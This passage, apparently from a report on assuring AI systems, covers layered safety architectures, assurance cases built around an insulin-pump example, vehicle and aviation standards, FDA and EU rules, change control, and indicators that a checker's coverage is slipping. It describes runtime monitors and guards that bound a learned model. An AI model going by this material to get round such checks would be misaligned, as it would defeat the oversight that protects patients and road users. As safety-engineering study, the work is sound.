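The calculations so far concern a checker that backs up a model. Some designs instead divide safety among layers with different jobs, and every layer must succeed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes such a design for agents that run on language models. Each layer has a contract that states what the layer assumes and the probability that it delivers its guarantee.

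Their example is a care-home robot with instructions to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed:

- The *user layer* checks the plan against the instructions and the home's policies before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that would disturb residents during rest periods.
- The *operational layer* checks whether current conditions are within the operational design domain. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there.
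- The *functional layer* limits speed and force while the robot moves, for example with a control barrier function.

The guarantee of each layer supplies the assumption of the next. If $U$, $O$ and $F$ are the events that the user, operational and functional layers deliver their guarantees, then

$$P(\text{safe}) = P(U)\,P(O \mid U)\,P(F \mid U, O).$$

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.857. The system is less reliable than any of its layers because success in one layer does not make up for failure in another. For example, moving gently does not make it acceptable to enter the wrong room. Overlap between failures also has the opposite effect from before. If each layer's failure rate stays the same, the system fails less often when the failures coincide, because fewer tasks have a failure.

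The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any three events, whether or not they are independent. Using it requires estimates of the three factors, and each guarantee must provide what the next layer needs. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the estimation is an open problem, and they describe the formulas as targets for certification, not as certificates that developers could use today. Each step a language-model agent takes depends on earlier ones, so standard methods for independent trials do not apply directly. Developers also have to estimate the probabilities again whenever they change the model.

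If only the separate success rates are known, here 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the system's probability of success is at least

$$0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77.$$

This bound is sound, but the supposedly tighter lower bound that Bensalem, Dong and colleagues also give is an upper bound. It adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together but leaves out the exact formula's subtraction of the probability that all three fail together. It therefore comes to 0.830, above the exact value of 0.826 calculated from the same figures. The chain rule is also exact, so its result of 0.857 should equal 0.826 too, which means the illustrative figures are inconsistent.

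They argue that an adequate design needs at least three layers, because the information for the three checks becomes available at different times. But they also count a single component that runs the checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries, so the claim is partly a matter of definition. A better argument for explicit boundaries is that an auditor can test each layer separately.

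Verifying a strict target takes many trials, even when developers test each layer separately. To keep the system's total failure probability below 0.00001, they could allow each layer a third of that. Each layer would then need about 900,000 trials without a failure, even if the trials were independent.

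## Making the safety case and keeping it valid after updates

To be persuaded by a failure rate, a regulator needs reasons to believe it and a statement of the conditions under which it holds. An assurance case provides both. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy with one claim about the whole system at the top. An argument breaks that claim into narrower ones, each supported by evidence such as a proof, a measurement or a trial.

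Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to be strong enough that no credible new information would change the conclusion, so reviewers should search for facts that might overturn it. They also want evidence to support a useful claim, so a record that a team tested its software to some standard means little without an argument for which faults the tests rule out.

### The case for an insulin controller

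Suppose a company wants to sell a pump in which a learned model proposes insulin doses and a fixed rule limits them. How much the assurance case can rely on the rule depends on what information the rule requires.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL at bedtime, confirmed by a finger-prick test, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL. If the rule allows at most 0.8 units above the correct basal rate during the whole night, the extra insulin can lower glucose by at most 40 mg/dL, to 70. This holds whatever the model proposes and whatever the sensor reads, so the company needs no evidence about either.

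The same rule undertreats other patients. Someone who goes to bed at 250 needs 2.8 units to reach 110, but the cap would leave them at about 210 all night. The designers can let the cap rise with the sensor reading, which works for both patients as long as the sensor is right. But if it reads 250 when the true value is 110, the rule permits 2.8 units, enough to kill the patient if nobody intervenes. The company's safety case therefore now has to cover the sensor as well.

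Its top claim might be that automatic dosing causes severe low glucose or ketoacidosis less than once in 10,000 patient-years, in adults with type 1 diabetes who use stated versions of the controller, sensor and pump. The figure is invented. Five narrower claims would support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The dose limits prevent severe low glucose | Hazard analysis, simulated patients, review by specialists | Exercise that makes the patient more sensitive to insulin |
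| Every automatic dose passes through the limits | Proof of the code, tests of its isolation from the model | A phone app that can send doses straight to the pump |
| The sensor is accurate enough for the limits | Trials against blood tests | A drug that raises the readings, or a new sensor |
| Stopping insulin is safe for as long as the fallback lasts | Trials of time-limited suspension | A patient who sleeps through the alarm |
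| These claims stay true in use | Monitoring, and tests after each update | An update that nobody assessed |

Reviewers can easily overlook the problem with exercise. If exercise doubles the first patient's insulin sensitivity, 0.8 units of insulin lower glucose from 110 to 30, even though the code enforces the limit.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a safety case also state which changes require revalidation. It warns against pooling evidence without considering common causes. For example, if the dosing trial and the sensor trial both excluded people who take paracetamol, their good results provide no evidence about those people, even when combined.

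### Guarding the AI or assuring it

The company could instead try to show that the dosing model itself is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the *trustworthiness perspective*. They contrast it with their own *dependability perspective*, in which developers trust the AI as little as possible and rely on simpler components to guard it. They see a spectrum between the two, based on how much the assurance case relies on the AI behaving well.

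They prefer guards mainly because testing cannot establish very low failure rates. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Commercial aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate of around one in a billion hours, and a billion hours is about 115,000 years. Aircraft engineers can still justify claiming that rate because they understand their designs well enough to expect few faults before testing begins, but nobody understands a large neural network that well.

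However, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard often needs AI to perceive the world. If an unmanned aircraft only has to stay within a certain block of airspace to be safe, conventional navigation equipment can check its position, but a car in traffic has no such simple boundary. An emergency brake without AI can be strongly assured, but it intervenes abruptly and addresses only some hazards. A guard with learned perception can act earlier and more gently, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no way to assure it as strongly.

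Their proposed compromise follows nuclear power stations, which have an ordinary control system, a limitation system that corrects problems early so that shutdowns are rare, and a simple shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to support the strong safety claim. In a car, an AI-based guard might change lanes to avoid an unidentified object, so that the conventional emergency brake seldom has to act. The developer then needs only modest evidence about the guard, because it just has to keep emergency stops acceptably rare.

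This division of work is sensible, but the strong claim covers only dangers that the brake can detect and avert. A forward-facing brake does little about a lorry approaching from the side, for example. For city driving, much of the safety claim would still depend on learned perception.

Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" aim for mathematical guarantees about an AI system's behaviour. They combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby consider these proposals speculative and object that the approach explicitly covers only three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system. It omits hazard analysis, the check that the requirements prevent the hazards, and the overall assurance case.

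According to the same paper, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements. The problems have been in the requirements themselves, as with the 737 MAX. AI-written proofs make a verifier more practical than it was in 2024, but they don't correct errors in the requirements.

The best argument for improving the main model instead of relying on guards starts with Bloomfield and Rushby's concession about learned perception. If guards need it, somebody has to find a way to assure learned components, and the same methods could be used on the main model. The argument is even stronger for clinical advice, where rules cannot catch the kind of errors that the emergency physician found in Wu and colleagues' study. A guard that refuses an answer also leaves the patient without advice, whereas a better model would give good advice.

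Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go too far for medicine when they urge engineers, in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, to stop trying to align models and start building systems that use AI safely. A developer can justify the safety claim for a nightly insulin cap without relying on the model, but a system that has to recognise a dangerous cough depends almost entirely on clinical competence, in the model or in its checker. The developer should test that competence directly instead of relying on the layers around it.

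### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D. The 2018 edition lets engineers split a requirement between independent elements, a method called *decomposition*. They can replace an ASIL D requirement with two at level B, with one at C and one at A, or with one at D and one that needs only ordinary quality management.

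The last option suits a car with a learned driving model and a separate checker, because the checker can carry the level D requirement while the model carries none. But the engineers must show that no common cause can make both fail. If the model and the checker use the same list of obstacles, the software that produces the list must also meet level D. If that software is a neural network, the engineers still have to show that a learned model meets level D, which they had hoped to avoid.

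ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions, but a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may be working as its developers built it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses such errors in vehicle AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard is agreed.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, centers on the safety case for an autonomous product and has extensive requirements for monitoring the product in service. ASTM F3269 describes how to bound a complex aircraft function with a monitor and a backup, much as Simplex does. ASTM first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021. All four documents are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding.

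### Rules for medical AI

Medical rules vary more in legal force. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, separate the binding duties in European device law from FDA guidance, some of which is still in draft. The position in late 2026 is:

| Document | Status | Relevance to a layered system |
|---|---|---|
| US special controls for automated insulin controllers | Binding | Clinical data, and safe behaviour when connections fail |
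| FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans | Final, non-binding | Planned updates without a new application |
| FDA guidance on the life cycle of AI devices | Draft since January 2025 | Evidence and maintenance throughout a device's life |
| FDA paper on generative AI devices | For discussion only | Possible tests before and after release |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Monitoring after sale |
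| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Adopted, but not yet applicable to medical devices | Risk management, logs and human oversight |

The FDA created the insulin controls in 2019, when it authorised Control-IQ. A manufacturer must specify which sensors and pumps may connect to its controller and ensure that they meet the specification. It must also show that treatment stays safe when the devices lose communication with each other. These requirements closely match the rows on sensors and fallbacks in the example case.

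Some clinical software does not need FDA device review. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a health professional's decision is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. The exemption relies on clinicians to catch errors, but in the trial with deliberately flawed advice, physicians often followed ChatGPT's recommendations even though they could have questioned them.

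The FDA plans to finalise its life-cycle guidance and to draft advice on generative AI during fiscal year 2027, which ends next September, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency stresses in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that its August discussion paper on generative AI sets no requirements. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper proposes grading risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Developers would test the software on benchmarks and then confirm the results with real or simulated patients. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as medical devices. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice,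 as RAPS's *GenAI* reported.

In the EU, a learned dosing model would normally count as high-risk under the AI Act, because it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment. Its provider would have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028. For a separate list of uses that includes emergency triage, they apply from 2 August 2026, which the Commission proposed postponing to as late as December 2027. Cars and aircraft remain mostly under their own approval laws, and later rules under those laws are to take the Act's requirements into account.

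### Updates that reopen the case

An assurance case describes a particular version of a system. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional cases assume the product is fairly stable and people manage each change, but that AI systems may change too quickly for anyone to maintain the case by hand.

After changing the model, the developer has to measure the checker's coverage again, unless the safety case relies on Littlewood and Rushby's bound. Terrosi and colleagues showed the need for this with a simulated car. After changing a rule, the developer has to revisit the hazard analysis, and the changed rule may conflict with other rules. A new sensor affects every claim that depends on its accuracy, even if the model and rules stay the same.

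Clinical language models have more parts that can change. HLTH (2026) lists the underlying model, the prompts, document retrieval, the guardrails and the software that coordinates them. Performance may also drift without any deliberate change to the device, for instance when the patient population changes. Lenz notes that FDA quality rules require new verification after a design change, so drift alone might not trigger it.

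An update to software outside both the model and the checker can invalidate the safety claim. In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 insulin pump, which runs Control-IQ. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down earlier than the user expected and stop delivering insulin. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths, and Tandem fixed the fault in a new version of the app. Dosing limits could not prevent this failure because they don't keep the pump running. The safety case for such a pump has to include the phone app, and an app update should trigger a test of battery life.

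### Approving changes in advance

Reviewing every update as a new product would discourage manufacturers from fixing known faults. The FDA's alternative is the *predetermined change control plan*, which it reviews together with the original device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

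- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

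Comparing each update with the original device keeps small losses from adding up beyond the allowed margin. Suppose the margin is two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose two points and pass, leaving the monitor ten points worse than the original.

In another example, about software that analyses photographs of skin lesions, the plan lets the manufacturer add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. It doesn't let the manufacturer add a heat-sensing camera or offer the software directly to patients, which would create risks that weren't considered in the plan. A planned change also needs a new application if the manufacturer cannot follow the protocol. In an example about ventilator settings, this happens because the manufacturer has to judge the retrained model against a different reference standard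 from the one it had promised to use.

These plans suit layered systems well if the tests cover the layers together, because testing the model alone would not reveal a drop in the checker's coverage. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will evaluate an update's effect on the device's other functions, verify that alarms still work, and return to an earlier version if necessary.

### Signs that a layer is weakening

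Some problems appear only in use. *Safety performance indicators* are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the assurance case still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep one metre away from pedestrians. Tracking how often cars come closer than that lets engineers learn of a problem before a collision. If one car often does so, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong.

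Most indicators have more than one explanation:

| Change | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The checker intervenes less often | The model makes fewer dangerous proposals | The checker detects fewer of them |
| Near misses increase | Staff report them more reliably | The layers act too late |
| Clinicians override more alerts | They correctly dismiss more false alarms | They dismiss alerts out of habit |
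| Inputs drift away from the test data | The system handles the new cases well | The measured coverage no longer applies |

Suppose a model made ten dangerous proposals a month and the checker stopped eight. After an update, the checker stops only four a month. If the model now makes five dangerous proposals, coverage is still 80% and one gets through. If the model still makes ten, coverage has halved to 40% and six get through. The intervention rate is the same in both cases, so a developer also needs to measure coverage directly, for example by replaying known hazards through the checker every week.

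Indicators can also test whether a correction worked. Most of the reported incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses came after the company's November 2025 software fix. The count does not prove that the fix made things worse, because part of the increase may reflect a growing fleet and closer attention. But it is strong evidence that the fix did not solve the problem, and a good reason to restrict driving near school buses until new tests indicate that the problem is solved.

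Little research covers this stage. Of the 262 papers on validating AI agents that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 mainly concerned how agents behave in evaluations and only 14 concerned whether the results remain valid over time. Aviation shows that continued safety work is worthwhile. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and fixing faults substantially improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying and some fixes are imperfect.

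### Whether a safety layer licenses a bad release

Critics can object that a safety layer gives developers an excuse to release a model that nobody should use. With a checker that stops 90% of dangerous decisions, a developer can release a model that makes ten times as many of them as an unguarded model and report the same accident rate. This arrangement is also more fragile, because accidents double if an update leaves the checker stopping only 80% of dangerous decisions.

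Defenders of external monitoring reply that no practical alternative gives stronger evidence, because engineers can understand and verify a small guard but not a large network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want policymakers to encourage or require such monitoring in high-risk systems.

The reply is convincing for a guard like the nightly insulin cap, whose protection does not depend on the model. It is much weaker for a validation agent that fails in the same cases as the model. The reply also compares only ways of justifying a release, although the developer could wait or choose a narrower use. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves suggest running an autonomous shuttle on its own track, where it would not need sophisticated perception to avoid other traffic.

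A gradual release can provide some of the missing evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers already have strong reasons to trust a design, about 10,000 hours of testing without failure could support a first year of 100,000 hours in a small fleet. That year's record would then support a larger fleet. Without those prior reasons, the first users are test subjects. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge Philip Koopman's criticism that early users face more risk, but they consider gradual release ethical if the risk is acceptable from the start.

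The FDA is considering a similar trade for generative AI. It would accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. Its caution is justified when the main safeguard is a validator with unknown coverage, because monitoring finds a dangerous error only after a patient has received the advice.

Regulators could answer much of the objection by setting one minimum standard for the model without its layers and another for the complete system. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5 looked almost as good as the stronger models once the layer and the handoff were in place, but it would fail almost any sensible minimum by itself.
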